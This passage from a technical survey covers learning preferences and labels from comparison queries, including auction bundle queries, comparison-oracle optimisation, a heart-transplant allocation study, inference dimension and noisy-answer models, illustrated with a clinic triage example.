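The auctioneer uses bisection to find the bundle size the first bidder needs, then finds two bundles of that size that satisfy this bidder. Finally, the auctioneer asks whether the second bidder would be satisfied with what remains after the first bidder gets one of these bundles. If not, the auctioneer gives the first bidder the other bundle. The second bidder has only one secret bundle, so if what remains is still unsatisfactory, no division would have satisfied both bidders.

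But Blum and colleagues also give an example in which finding the best option is much harder than predicting answers. An auctioneer has 100 items, arranged in a ten-by-ten grid. One bidder is satisfied with any complete row, and the other with any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer cannot give one bidder a row and the other a column. A coin is then tossed for each item. The first bidder is also satisfied with the bundle of all items whose coin lands heads, and the second with the bundle of all items whose coin lands tails.

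An auctioneer who knows nothing about the coin tosses can still predict the answers for almost every random bundle, but has to find out how the coins landed to satisfy both bidders. A question about a bundle without a complete row or column has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting a yes, so the auctioneer needs at least 510 questions on average. With 400 items, the auctioneer needs more than half a million.

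### Finding the best set by comparisons

Such secret combinations cannot exist if the value of a set is the sum of its elements' values. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this additivity helps.

In their setting, there are n elements with unknown costs and a list of N allowed sets of elements. For example, the elements could be roads and the allowed sets routes between two towns. The learner can ask which of two allowed sets has the lower total cost, but it cannot ask about single elements or sets not on the list. The learner can find the set with the lowest total cost using O(n log² n · log N) comparisons, whatever sets are on the list. Since n elements have only 2ⁿ subsets, this is at most about n², ignoring logarithmic factors.

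The result also applies to decision rules when each case has two possible decisions. The elements are the sampled cases, and each case's weight is its utility gap. Each rule corresponds to the set of cases it gets wrong, so the best rule is the one whose set has the smallest total weight. A learner that compares whole rules on the sample can therefore find the best one exactly, without the error that Comptron makes when it estimates the gaps. However, a question may involve every case in the sample.

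The theorem is unnecessary for the clinic's tablet. A pain threshold can divide 100 patients in at most 101 ways, so the learner can keep the winner of each comparison and compare it with the next rule, which takes 100 questions. The theorem is useful when there are far more rules than cases.

### Why so few comparisons are enough

The proof uses the fact that the answers to some comparisons imply the answers to others. Suppose the learner has sorted three rules from best to worst. The first is wrong in cases a and c, the second in b and c, and the third in b and d. The first two are both wrong in c, so the gap in b must be at least as large as the gap in a. Likewise, the second and third are both wrong in b, so the gap in d must be at least as large as the gap in c. A fourth rule that is wrong in a and d therefore cannot be better than the first, and the learner can discard it without comparing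 the two.

More generally, the learner can add up the differences between neighbouring sets in a list sorted by increasing cost, using each difference any number of times, and the total cost is never negative. If adding such a sum to the lowest-cost set on the list gives another set, that set cannot have a lower cost.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues define the *conic dimension* k as the length of the longest list of sets in which no set's comparison with the first follows from the order of the sets before it. A counting argument shows that k is O(n log n). The difference between two neighbouring sets in a sorted list is a list of n numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. A sorted list of k sets has k − 1 such differences, which form 2^(k−1) subsets, but the sums of these subsets can take at most (2k − 1)ⁿ values. Once k is much larger than n log n, two different subsets must have the same sum, and the learner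 can use this equality to deduce one of the comparisons from the earlier ones.

The algorithm repeats three steps until few sets are left:

1. Pick about 2k of the remaining sets at random.
2. Sort them, which takes O(k log k) comparisons.
3. Discard every set that the sorted sample shows to be no better than the best one in the sample.

On average, each round discards at least half of the sets. If the N remaining sets are ordered from best to worst, a set survives only if its comparison with the sample's best does not follow from the sampled sets that come before it. Each such set had a 2k/N chance of being in the sample, but by the definition of k, the sample can contain at most k of them. The average number of survivors is therefore at most k divided by 2k/N, which is N/2. About log N rounds are enough, and multiplying this by the number of comparisons needed to sort in each round gives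 the bound.

The learner may need exponential time even when it makes few comparisons, because it has to check every remaining set in each round and there may be exponentially many. For some families, computer scientists believe that finding the set with the lowest cost takes exponential time even if all the costs are known. There can also be too many questions for a person to answer. With 100 elements and close to 2¹⁰⁰ allowed sets, n log² n · log N is about 440,000.

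Structured problems can be much easier. Suppose the learner wants the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network without forming a loop. When two such sets differ in only one link, comparing them shows which of the two links has the lower weight. With these comparisons, the learner can find the best set using O(n log n) questions and little computation. For shortest routes through a network of n points, Cohen-Addad and colleagues give a method that takes O(n³) comparisons and a similar amount of time.

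Settling for a satisfactory option can reduce the number of comparisons further. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations*, divide m items among several people so that nobody envies anyone else once a single item is removed. For a fixed number of people, their method needs only O(log m) comparisons of bundles, while checking whether a given division meets this condition can take a number proportional to m. However, their bound also grows with the eighth power of the number of people. For ten siblings dividing an inheritance of 1,400 items, a case the paper mentions, that factor alone is 100 million.

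### A policy for heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* applies some of these methods to the allocation of donor hearts in the United States. The goal was to learn what people value in an allocation policy and then compute a policy that achieves it.

They first show why they need a restrictive model of utility. Suppose we know only that two people's utilities are monotone, meaning that improving one outcome never makes an option worse. In the worst case, the information needed to find the option with the highest total utility for both people grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. So does the number of questions, since the answer to a comparison carries less than two bits. All the options in this result lie on part of a sphere where none is better than another on every outcome, so monotonicity doesn't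 help the learner find the best one.

The researchers therefore assumed that utility is a weighted sum of six outcomes, and tried to recover the weights. For each of the first 30 questions, the learner finds a central point among all the weights that fit the answers so far. It then constructs two imaginary policies that differ in the direction in which the weights are most uncertain and that would be equally good if the central weights were correct, so either answer rules out a good part of the remaining weights.

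This often works quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to reach a given accuracy. If the weights are still uncertain, the learner switches to the method of Cohen-Addad and colleagues, which finds a person's best option. The researchers can use this method to find the weights because, among all profiles of outcomes at a distance of 1 from the origin, the best one for a person points in the same direction as that person's weights. The learner can therefore search millions of imaginary profiles for the person's favourite and read off the weights.

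In simulations without noise, this hybrid method needed about as many questions as Ge and colleagues' bisection algorithm. With noisy answers, its error was 30% lower, which is one of the main reasons the researchers used it.

Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study. They answered 17 to 74 questions (39.8 on average), then ten random questions as a check. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers to the random questions, or 80.0% excluding those where people said the policies were too close to call. Language models that also had participants' written explanations predicted no better than the linear utilities.

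Most of the wrong predictions were for near-ties. If we excuse those where the predicted utilities differ by no more than 0.1, accuracy rises to 91.2%. This is somewhat reassuring because mistakes about near-ties cause little regret, although a generous enough margin would make any model look accurate. The method guarantees weights within 0.05 of the true ones, but only if people answer without mistakes and have linear utilities. An accuracy of about 80% suggests that at least one of these assumptions fails.

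The researchers averaged the weights across participants and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. The table compares this policy with two others in a simulation using data from April to December 2019.

| Outcome (average weight) | Current policy | Most life years first | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor (0.37) | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list (0.28) | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
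| Transplants within a year of listing (0.12) | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients (0.10) | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients (0.09) | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per donor heart (0.04) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |
| Share of the best possible utility in hindsight | 66% | 92% | 95% |

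The optimised policy is much better than the current one by this measure, with a total gain of 0.133. A policy that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most life years achieves 0.122 of that gain without using anyone's answers. The elicited weights mainly helped disadvantaged patients. A comparison with a policy optimised for six equal weights would help show how much the 40 questions contributed.

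Fewer questions might be enough if the goal is only to find the best policy. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) find a nearly optimal policy for a person with unknown linear weights, using a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. Their method also works if people compare small sets of example runs instead of whole policies. Example runs may be easier to picture than national averages.

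Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that, for a large group of voters with linear utilities, one comparison from each voter is enough to find the candidate with the highest total utility. These comparisons don't show how widely voters' weights differ, so the learner can't tell whether that candidate is good for nearly everyone or very good for some and bad for others. With two comparisons per voter, the learner can recover the whole distribution of weights.

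## Combining item comparisons with labels to save questions

The voters and the clinic manager in the previous section each wanted one best option. A clinic may instead want to know whether each patient in a large pool is an urgent case. Labelling them all would take a lot of the nurse's time. Xu and colleagues and Kane and colleagues both study how item comparisons can replace most of the labels.

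### A ranking without a threshold

Both kinds of answer depend on a score s(x), which is above zero if the case is urgent. Xu and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every score does not change any of the comparisons.

In the clinic, a natural score is the benefit of being seen immediately:

s(x) = u(x, see now) − u(x, wait)

The score is 0.9 for chest tightness, −0.1 for a sore throat and −0.3 for a sprained ankle. The nurse can compare two scores by saying which patient should go first if only one doctor is free. She would rank the chest patient first, then the throat patient, then the ankle patient. If every score were 0.2 higher, her ranking would be the same, but the throat patient's score would be 0.1, so the clinic should see that patient now too. A single label for the throat patient can distinguish these two situations, which comparisons alone cannot do.

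Xu and colleagues prove that a learner with comparisons still needs as many labels as one that already knows the order of the cases and only has to find the threshold. Comparisons therefore save no labels when the order is known in advance.

With this wording, an item comparison is also a 2-comparison. Asking whether the chest patient or the ankle patient should go first is the same as asking which total is larger:

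u(chest, now) + u(ankle, wait)  or  u(chest, wait) + u(ankle, now)

The answers give the order of the utility gaps among patients who should be seen now, and separately among those who can wait. But we can't tell from them how a gap in one group compares with a gap in the other, and the choice between pain thresholds of 3 and 8 depended on that comparison. Even a complete ranking with every label wouldn't be enough to make that choice.

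### What sorting costs

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients and no records that would help the learner predict their labels. Without comparisons, the learner needs all 1,000 labels. With comparisons, it can first sort the patients by urgency, which takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or 10,000 for 1,000 patients. The threshold can then be in any of 1,001 places, and each label halves the possibilities, so 10 labels are enough.

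The learner has replaced 990 labels with about 10,000 comparisons. This saves time only if a comparison takes less than about a tenth as long as a label. For example, if the nurse needs two minutes to label a patient, she must make each comparison in under 12 seconds. With a million patients, the break-even point falls to about a twentieth, because the number of comparisons per patient grows with log₂ n.

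But a full sort gives the learner more information than it needs. Cui and Sato (2020) note in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* that labelling a case only requires knowing which side of the threshold it is on, not how it ranks against every other case.

1. It sorts 31 random patients, which takes at most 124 comparisons, and uses five labels to find the two neighbours on either side of the threshold.
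2. It compares each of the other 969 patients with one of these two, and with the other if necessary. Anyone more urgent than the urgent neighbour is urgent, and anyone less urgent than the other neighbour can wait. This takes about 1,450 comparisons.
3. About 60 patients remain between the two neighbours. Sorting them and finding the threshold takes about 300 more comparisons and six labels.

The total is about 1,900 comparisons and 11 labels, so using comparisons now lowers the overall cost as long as each one costs less than about half as much as a label.

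However, the total number of questions cannot fall below 1,000. Suppose we link every two patients whom the nurse compares. If a linked group contains no labelled patient, adding a large enough number to all the scores in the group changes labels without changing any of the nurse's answers. Each group therefore needs at least one label. Linking g patients also takes at least g − 1 comparisons, so a group of g patients needs at least g questions. Without other information about the patients, item comparisons can replace harder questions with easier ones, but they can't reduce the total below 1,000.

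Cui and Sato also propose a way to do without labels. They add a second kind of comparison, in which the nurse says which of two cases is more uncertain, meaning closer to the threshold. Her answer depends on each score's distance from zero, so it can change when all the scores shift. If she never errs, the learner can find the most uncertain of 1,000 patients with 999 of these questions, then ask her whether each of the other 999 is more or less urgent than that patient. This settles every label except the most uncertain patient's. But a nurse who can say which case is closer to the threshold must already have a threshold in mind, so she might find it just as easy to give labels.

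### When a few answers imply the rest

To reduce the total number of questions, the learner has to use the information it has about the patients. Suppose the clinic records two measurements for each patient, and the score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The weights and the constant are unknown.

The nurse labels three patients as urgent: A with measurements (4, 4), B with (6, 3) and C with (3, 7). She also says that A is the least urgent of the three. A fourth patient, D, has measurements (7, 5). Since D = A + 2(B − A) + (C − A), the scores satisfy

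s(D) = s(A) + 2[s(B) − s(A)] + [s(C) − s(A)]

Neither bracket can be negative, because A is the least urgent, and s(A) is positive. So D must be urgent, and the learner doesn't have to ask whether it is.

The three labels alone would not have been enough. A score of 11 minus the sum of the two measurements also makes A, B and C urgent, but gives D a score of −1. The comparisons rule out this score because it makes A the most urgent of the three.

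Kane and colleagues measure how often such inferences are possible by the *inference dimension* of a class of rules. This is the smallest number k such that, in any set of k cases, at least one label follows from the labels and comparisons of the others, whichever rule in the class is correct. For thresholds on a line, k is 3, even without comparisons. If all three cases have the same label, the middle one's label follows from the outer two. Otherwise, the label of one of the outer cases follows from the other two.

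For linear rules with two measurements, k is 5 with comparisons, but no finite k exists without them. A straight line can separate any one point on a circle from all the others, so with labels alone the learner may have to ask about every case.

When k is small, the learner can label most cases by inference. In each round, it picks 4k of the remaining cases at random, asks for their labels and sorts them, which takes O(k log k) questions. If we add one more random case, we have 4k + 1 in total. As long as at least k cases are left, one case's label follows from the others, so we can set that case aside and repeat. This sets aside at least 3k + 2 cases, more than three quarters of the total. The added case is as likely to be among them as any other, so its label follows from the rest with probability above 3/4.

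On average, each round settles more than three quarters of the remaining cases, so the learner needs about log n rounds and O(k log k log n) questions in total.

For two measurements, Kane and colleagues give a simple version that uses 30 labels and at most 30 comparisons per round. At least half the time, a round settles at least half of the remaining patients. Getting from a million patients down to 30 therefore takes about 30 rounds, or 1,800 questions. Starting from 1,000 patients takes about 10 rounds, or 600 questions, so the saving is much smaller.

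With three or more measurements, the inference dimension can be infinite. Kane and colleagues construct examples in which any single patient could be the only exception, and the answers about all the other patients would be the same whether or not there was an exception. The learner then has to ask about essentially every patient. Kane and colleagues also identify two conditions that rule this out.

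| Linear rules with | Questions needed to label n cases, ignoring smaller factors |
|---|---|
| two measurements | log n |
| three or more measurements, no other assumption | n in the worst case |
| each case described in at most B bits | B log n |
| d measurements and a large margin | d log(ρ/γ) log n |

Here γ is the *margin*, the distance between the boundary and the nearest case, and ρ is the distance from the origin to the farthest case. The bound depends only logarithmically on the margin, so reducing the margin from a tenth of ρ to a millionth of ρ multiplies the bound by six. But a large margin is not enough if the number of measurements grows with the number of cases.

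The result for short descriptions uses the same kind of counting argument as Cohen-Addad and colleagues' conic dimension. For example, a questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no items has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. If urgency is a weighted sum of the answers, labelling every set without comparisons could take more than a million labels. With comparisons, it takes on the order of 20², or 400, questions, times logarithmic factors. The computation may still take a very long time, as with Cohen-Addad and colleagues' algorithm.

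All these results assume that some rule in the class is always right. Kane and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the labels come from a person, whose own rule is presumably fairly simple. But even if the nurse follows a simple rule, she may be using information that the clinic doesn't record, such as whether a patient is sweating. In that case, the equation for s(D) no longer holds and the learner may infer wrong labels.

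### Typical patients instead of the worst case

The worst case for three or more measurements requires a very particular arrangement of patients. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020) consider patients drawn from a distribution that is neither too spread out nor too concentrated near any possible boundary. They define the *average inference dimension* as the probability that, in a random sample of n patients, no label follows from the others. For these distributions, the probability shrinks extremely fast as n grows, so in a large sample at least one label nearly always follows from the others.

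They also show that the savings require both comparisons and the freedom to choose questions. The table gives their results for d measurements spread evenly over a ball, where ε is the share of patients the learner is allowed to mislabel.

| Learner | Questions or cases needed | Effect of making ε ten times smaller when d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its questions, labels only | at least order (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | lower bound grows 6.6 times |
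| Gets random cases, labels and comparisons | at least order 1/ε | lower bound grows 10 times |
| Chooses its questions, labels and comparisons | about d log(1/ε) | adds a fixed number |

The difficult boundaries are those that cut off only a thin slice of the ball, so that very few patients are urgent. A learner with only labels has to find the slice, which could be in many places. Comparisons between random patients don't solve this, again because of shift invariance. A boundary that cuts off a slice and a parallel one that just misses the ball give the same ranking of all the patients, so the learner has to wait until a patient from the slice turns up.

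A learner that chooses its comparisons can first estimate the weights. As in the work of Ge and colleagues, the answer to a comparison depends only on the difference between two patients, because the unknown constant cancels. The learner then ranks the patients by estimated score and uses labels to find the threshold. Hopkins and colleagues prove that this works for *log-concave* distributions, which include normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes. The learner must know the distribution unless the measurements are already uncorrelated and on a standard scale.

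A different algorithm in the same paper never labels a patient wrongly but may give no label for a small share ε of patients. It needs about d log²(1/ε) questions. Using labels alone takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) questions, so with ten measurements this lower bound grows by a factor of more than 30,000 each time ε becomes ten times smaller. A clinic might well prefer this algorithm, because the tablet could send every patient it can't label to the nurse. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to answers that are sometimes wrong.

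### Sorting in groups

Xu and colleagues focus on using fewer labels. Their algorithm, *ADGAC* (Active Data Generation with Adversarial Comparisons), labels a batch of cases in four steps.

1. It sorts the batch using item comparisons.
2. It divides the sorted list into groups of equal size.
3. It picks the middle group, asks for the labels of a few random cases in it, and takes the majority label. If this is "urgent", the threshold is in this group or below it, and otherwise it is above. The learner repeats this on the remaining groups until one is left.
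4. It labels every case above that group as urgent and every case below it as able to wait. Cases in the group itself get the majority label of those it sampled there.

Suppose the learner has 1,000 patients and is allowed to mislabel up to 10% of them. ADGAC then uses 20 groups of 50 and finds the threshold in about five steps. With five labels per step, it needs about 25 labels. If the nurse makes no mistakes, only the group that contains the threshold has mixed labels, so at most 50 patients can get the wrong label.

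An ordinary search would have found the exact threshold with 10 labels. The groups are useful because they make the search less sensitive to wrong answers. One label per group would be enough for a nurse who never makes mistakes.

ADGAC still sorts the whole batch, so on its own it has the same break-even problem. Xu and colleagues therefore use it inside an active learner that tracks which rules could still be correct. In each round, the learner draws new patients, sets aside those on whom all the remaining rules agree, and uses ADGAC to label the rest. It then discards the rules that disagree with too many of these labels.

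The next table shows how the number of questions grows in this combined method. Every entry also has a factor of about log(1/ε), and the table leaves out smaller factors.

| Class of rules | Labels needed without comparisons | Labels needed with comparisons | All questions with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class | dθ | 1 | dθ |
| Linear rules | d, or d² with a fast algorithm | 1 | d |

In this table, d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules with the threshold fixed at zero, d equals the number of measurements. The *disagreement coefficient* θ describes how quickly the learner runs out of patients to ask about, and it is small if nearly correct rules disagree about only a few patients. The row for linear rules assumes a log-concave distribution.

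For 50 measurements and an error of 0.001, the number of labels falls from about 500 to about 10, ignoring constants, while the total number of questions stays at about 500. Xu and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about log(1/ε) labels and d log(1/ε) questions in total, so no algorithm can do much better on either count.

So if the learner can already use the patients' measurements to avoid most labels, comparisons replace the remaining labels roughly one for one. They are then worthwhile if they are somewhat cheaper than labels, although how much cheaper depends on the constants. This condition is much easier to meet than the one-tenth threshold, but it depends on θ being small. Kane and colleagues point out that this method can use more than 1/ε comparisons.

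### When there are more than two labels

If the nurse must choose one of ten doses for each patient, the learner can also ask her to compare two doses for the same patient. These are within-case comparisons, which Yona and colleagues call label comparisons. Each comparison eliminates one label, so finding the best of k labels takes k − 1 comparisons, or nine per patient with ten doses.

The learner can often avoid most of these questions. Suppose the best dose depends only on body weight, and the nurse's preference between any two doses changes at most once as weight increases. The ten doses then have nine boundaries between them. To find one boundary among 1,000 patients, the learner needs the best dose for about 10 of them, and finding each best dose takes nine comparisons. If it searches for each boundary separately, it needs up to 9 × 10 × 9 = 810 comparisons.

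But each boundary separates only two neighbouring doses, so the learner can compare just those two. Finding all nine boundaries then takes about 90 comparisons. If the learner doesn't know which doses are neighbours, it can sort them by comparing pairs of doses for the lightest and the heaviest patient, which takes about 66 more. In general, Yona and colleagues show that with one measurement, the number of comparisons grows roughly in proportion to k, but it grows roughly with k² if the learner finds the best label for each chosen case.

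When there is more than one measurement, Yona and colleagues represent the possible boundaries with a *neighbourhood graph*, which links two labels if they share a boundary. The learner finds a rule for each linked pair and gives a new case the label that wins the largest share of its comparisons with neighbouring labels. This saves questions only if most pairs of labels are not linked, which is more likely when there are many more labels than measurements. The learner also has to know the graph, and Yona and colleagues give an efficient way to find it only when there is a single measurement.

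They trained a related method on 60,000 drawings from 345 categories. The method needed fewer comparisons than finding the best label for each chosen drawing, but the advantage was smaller when the graph had more links. The answers came from a linear model instead of people, and the learner had the graph, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

If the learner can't choose its questions, label comparisons may not help. Yona and colleagues prove that with one measurement and k labels, the learner needs at least on the order of k/ε random cases in the worst case, even if each comes with a full ranking of the labels. In their proof, two rules can disagree about the best label in one case while ranking the labels identically in all the others. The learner has to see that one case to decide between the rules, and the best label there is enough to do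 so. The result assumes that the class contains a rule that is always right. If it doesn't, the lower part of a ranking can matter, as it did when the clinic had to choose between observing the chest patient and letting her wait.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study a different kind of question for problems with many labels. For each random case, the learner can pick one set of labels from a fixed list and ask whether the correct label is in it. In their example, one of several species of bacteria is causing an infection, and each drug works against a known set of species. Giving a drug shows whether the responsible species is in that drug's set.

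How informative such questions are depends on the sets available. With 16 possible species, identifying the right one can take 15 questions if each drug works against only one species, but four questions are enough if the doctor can always find a drug that works against half of the remaining species. Hutton and colleagues combine these question counts over cases whose labels can vary independently, and call the largest total the *query dimension* D. The learner needs at least about D/ε cases and at most about D²/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the available sets can always split the remaining labels fairly evenly, about D/ε cases are enough.

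These bounds don't apply directly to label comparisons. Knowing that 20 mg is the best dose doesn't determine whether 5 mg is better than 10 mg, whereas knowing the correct label always determines whether it belongs to a given set. But a comparison between two doses may rule out only one possibility, like a drug that works against only one species, so finding the best of k doses for a single patient takes k − 1 comparisons, while finding the correct label with questions about sets can take as few as log₂ k questions.

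## Noisy answers and what they cost

Most of the question counts so far assume that the nurse never makes a mistake. If she does, the learner needs more answers, and how many more depends on which questions she tends to get wrong.

### Models of error

Under *bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, each answer is wrong with probability at most η, where η is a fixed number below one half. For example, a hurried nurse might misread one question in ten, whether it is about a heart attack or a sore throat.

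In *random utility models*, the nurse is more likely to make a mistake when two options are close in utility. The nurse picks the better option with probability F(d), where d is the difference in utility. F(d) is 1/2 at d = 0 and rises towards 1 as d grows. It is 1/(1 + e^(−d)) in the Bradley–Terry model and the cumulative normal distribution in the Thurstone–Mosteller model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually give very similar results when fitted to data. Under Bradley–Terry, the nurse picks the better option 73% of the time if the difference is 1, but only 52.5% of the time if it is 0.1. These figures depend on the unit of utility. For a nurse who is ten times as consistent, F(10d) replaces F(d).

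The *Tsybakov condition* also lets the error rate approach one half near ties, but it limits how quickly or how often this happens. Hopkins and colleagues require the probability of a correct answer to exceed one half by at least a multiple of d^(κ−1) when the utility difference d is small. Setting κ = 1 gives bounded noise, and κ = 2 fits Bradley–Terry, where the excess is about d/4. Ge and colleagues instead limit the share of pairs on which the person is close to guessing. For example, if utility differences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a nurse whose answers follow Bradley–Terry is within 2.5 percentage points of guessing on 10% of pairs, and within 0.25 points on 1%.

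An *adversarial noise* model limits the share of wrong answers but not which answers are wrong. For instance, a nurse might underrate the urgency of patients who don't complain, so all her mistakes concern the same group.

With *persistent noise*, the learner gets the same answer each time it repeats a question, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a nurse who wrongly believes that a certain rash is harmless will say so every time. Persistent noise can occur together with any of the other kinds. Hopkins and colleagues assume it because they consider it realistic for a human expert.

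### The price of asking again

If errors are not persistent, the learner can ask the same question T times and follow the majority. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. On average, the number of correct answers exceeds T/2 by T(1 − 2e)/2, and its standard deviation is at most √T/2. The margin is therefore at least (1 − 2e)√T standard deviations. To keep this number constant as e changes, T must be proportional to

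1 / (1 − 2e)²

At e = 0.3, this factor is 1/0.4² = 6.25, and it has to be multiplied by a number that depends on the required confidence. Asking three times lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion from 30% to about 22%, and asking 15 times lowers it to about 5%.

Under Bradley–Terry, the factor depends on the utility difference.

| Utility difference | Better option wins | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.7 |
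| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 40,000 |

For a small difference d, the factor is about 4/d², so halving the difference quadruples the number of answers needed. At a difference of 0.1, the learner needs roughly 1,100 answers for the majority to be wrong only 5% of the time.

### Comptron with noisy answers

Bhatia and colleagues' version of Comptron for noisy answers, *Rob-Comptron*, repeats each bisection question about 1/(1 − 2η)² times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and takes the majority answer. The logarithmic factor is needed because the majority has to be right for every question. With 100 patients and k = 16, Comptron asks 496 questions. If η = 0.3, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 116 repetitions of each question are enough for all 496 majorities to be right with 95% probability. That makes about 57,500 answers in total,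 for the same accuracy as before.

This guarantee assumes a single bound η, which is doubtful under a random utility model because bisection tends to produce near-ties. In the earlier example, where the earache gap was 0.3 times the chest gap, the two totals differed by 1.44 in the first round, 0.36 in the second and 0.54 in the third. Under Bradley–Terry, the nurse's error rates would be 19%, 41% and 37%. For a patient whose gap is exactly half the largest, the first question is a tie.

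The repeated copies help, though. By the last round, the gap as a fraction of the largest gap is within 2/k of the fraction being tested, but the question includes k/2 copies of the case, so the totals can still differ by as much as the largest gap. If the gaps range evenly from zero to the largest, the average difference in the last round is half the largest gap, whatever k is. Still, with 100 patients and k = 16, about 17 of the 297 bisection questions would have totals that differ by at most a tenth of the largest gap, and no fixed η below one half covers all such cases.

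Wrong answers to these questions may do little harm. Suppose a patient's gap is 0.51 of the largest and the nurse's answers wrongly place it below 0.5. The later questions are then further from a tie, and correct answers to them lead to an estimate of 0.5, only 0.01 too low. So although the assumption of a uniform bound looks wrong for random utility models, a slightly weaker guarantee could probably hold without it.

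Ge and colleagues use near-ties this way in the noisy version of their bisection algorithm. When the votes on a question split almost evenly, the learner concludes that the person's weights lie close to the cut and stops searching in that direction. The learner needs about 1/(p₀ − 1/2)² repetitions, multiplied by a factor for confidence, where p₀ = F(ε/√(m − 1)).

This is efficient in the theoretical sense, but it can require an enormous number of questions. With six features and ε = 0.05, the noiseless algorithm took about 25 questions. Under Bradley–Terry, the formula in the proof gives about 800,000 repetitions of each question for 95% confidence, and still about 8,000 for a person who is ten times as consistent.

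### Near-ties and prediction

Without noise, the number of random pairs needed to predict a person's preferences grows in proportion to 1/ε. Ge and colleagues prove that it can grow exponentially with 1/ε when answers are noisy. This happens for some distributions of pairs under any random utility model in which F is continuous at zero, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. Ignoring constants, the number of answers needed is then about 22,000 for ε = 0.1 and 485 million for ε = 0.05.

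In the proof, the learner sees only one pair, and its two options are almost tied. The person's answers are so close to coin tosses that the learner needs a huge number of them to work out which option she prefers. If it gets this wrong, it will be wrong about every future pair. Because the options can be arbitrarily close to tied, no fixed number of answers is enough for every distribution.

The goal here is to predict the person's true preference rather than her next answer, because her answers are so noisy that nobody could predict the next one much better than chance.

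Ge and colleagues also give a positive result for *well-behaved* distributions, which are roughly those where the features don't cluster too tightly, leave no holes near the centre, and rarely take extreme values. Near-ties are then uncommon enough for the Tsybakov condition to hold, and the number of answers needed grows only as a power of the number of features and of 1/ε. That power may be large, because it depends on how common near-ties are.

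### Whether mistakes about near-ties matter

A learner that gets the pair in the proof wrong loses almost no utility, because the two options are almost equally good. This suggests the share of wrong predictions is a poor measure of success when the goal is to choose well.

This reply is convincing for a single choice. Suppose the learner asks the same question T times and follows the majority, with answers drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. The majority is rarely wrong unless the two options are close in utility, and then choosing the worse one loses little. The expected loss is at most about 0.34/√T, whatever the difference in utility. After 100 answers it is at most about 0.034, and it is largest when the utilities differ by about 0.15.

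Small mistakes matter more when they accumulate. Suppose there are 20 options, each 0.02 worse than the one before. The learner starts with the best and works down the list, comparing each option once with the current winner and keeping whichever wins. Each comparison is nearly a coin toss, so the final winner is usually one of the last few options. Its utility is about 0.36 below the best, although no single mistake needs to lower the utility by much.

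Inference can also turn a wrong answer about a near-tie into a larger error. Suppose a learner uses Kane and colleagues' method, and the patients' measurements imply that s(D) = s(A) + 50[s(B) − s(A)]. A's score is 0.5 and B's is 0.48, but the nurse says that B is more urgent. The learner then infers that D is urgent, although D's true score is −0.5.

Small losses also add up when one rule decides many cases. A rule that loses 0.02 per patient loses 200 over 10,000 patients, the same total loss as making 222 patients with chest tightness wait.

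### Ranking items under random utility

*Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) defines accuracy in a way that allows errors on near-ties but not this kind of drift. A ranking is ε-accurate if it misorders two items only when their utilities differ by less than ε. In the example with 20 options, a ranking with ε = 0.05 could not put the best option near the bottom.

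In each round, a person sees all the items and either ranks them or names only a favourite. The errors in the person's utilities have a variance of at most V and a log-concave distribution, such as the normal or logistic. With full rankings, any method that is right with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of

(V / ε²) log(1/δ)

rounds. Alovisetti and colleagues give an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors and needs to know only V, not the shape of the distribution. When there are just two items, a ranking is a single pairwise comparison. The quadratic cost of repetition is therefore not a flaw of majority voting, since no other way of analysing the answers avoids it in the worst case.

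If the person names only a favourite, the lower bound is 1/P_min times as large, where P_min is the probability of coming first for the item least likely to do so. For example, if the worst of ten summaries comes first in one round out of 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times as large. The learner can compare the bottom two summaries only by how often each comes first, and both rarely do.

Alovisetti and colleagues point out that an earlier result seemed more favourable because it measured differences in e^u instead of u, so swapping items with very low utilities barely affects the measure. If the goal is only to find the best summary, that may be the more sensible measure.

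### Errors in comparisons between patients

Random utility models assume that mistakes occur across all near-ties. Xu and colleagues don't assume this in their analysis of ADGAC, the algorithm that sorts patients and then uses labels to find the threshold. They count a comparison as wrong only if the nurse ranks a patient who can wait above an urgent one, so misordering two urgent patients doesn't count.

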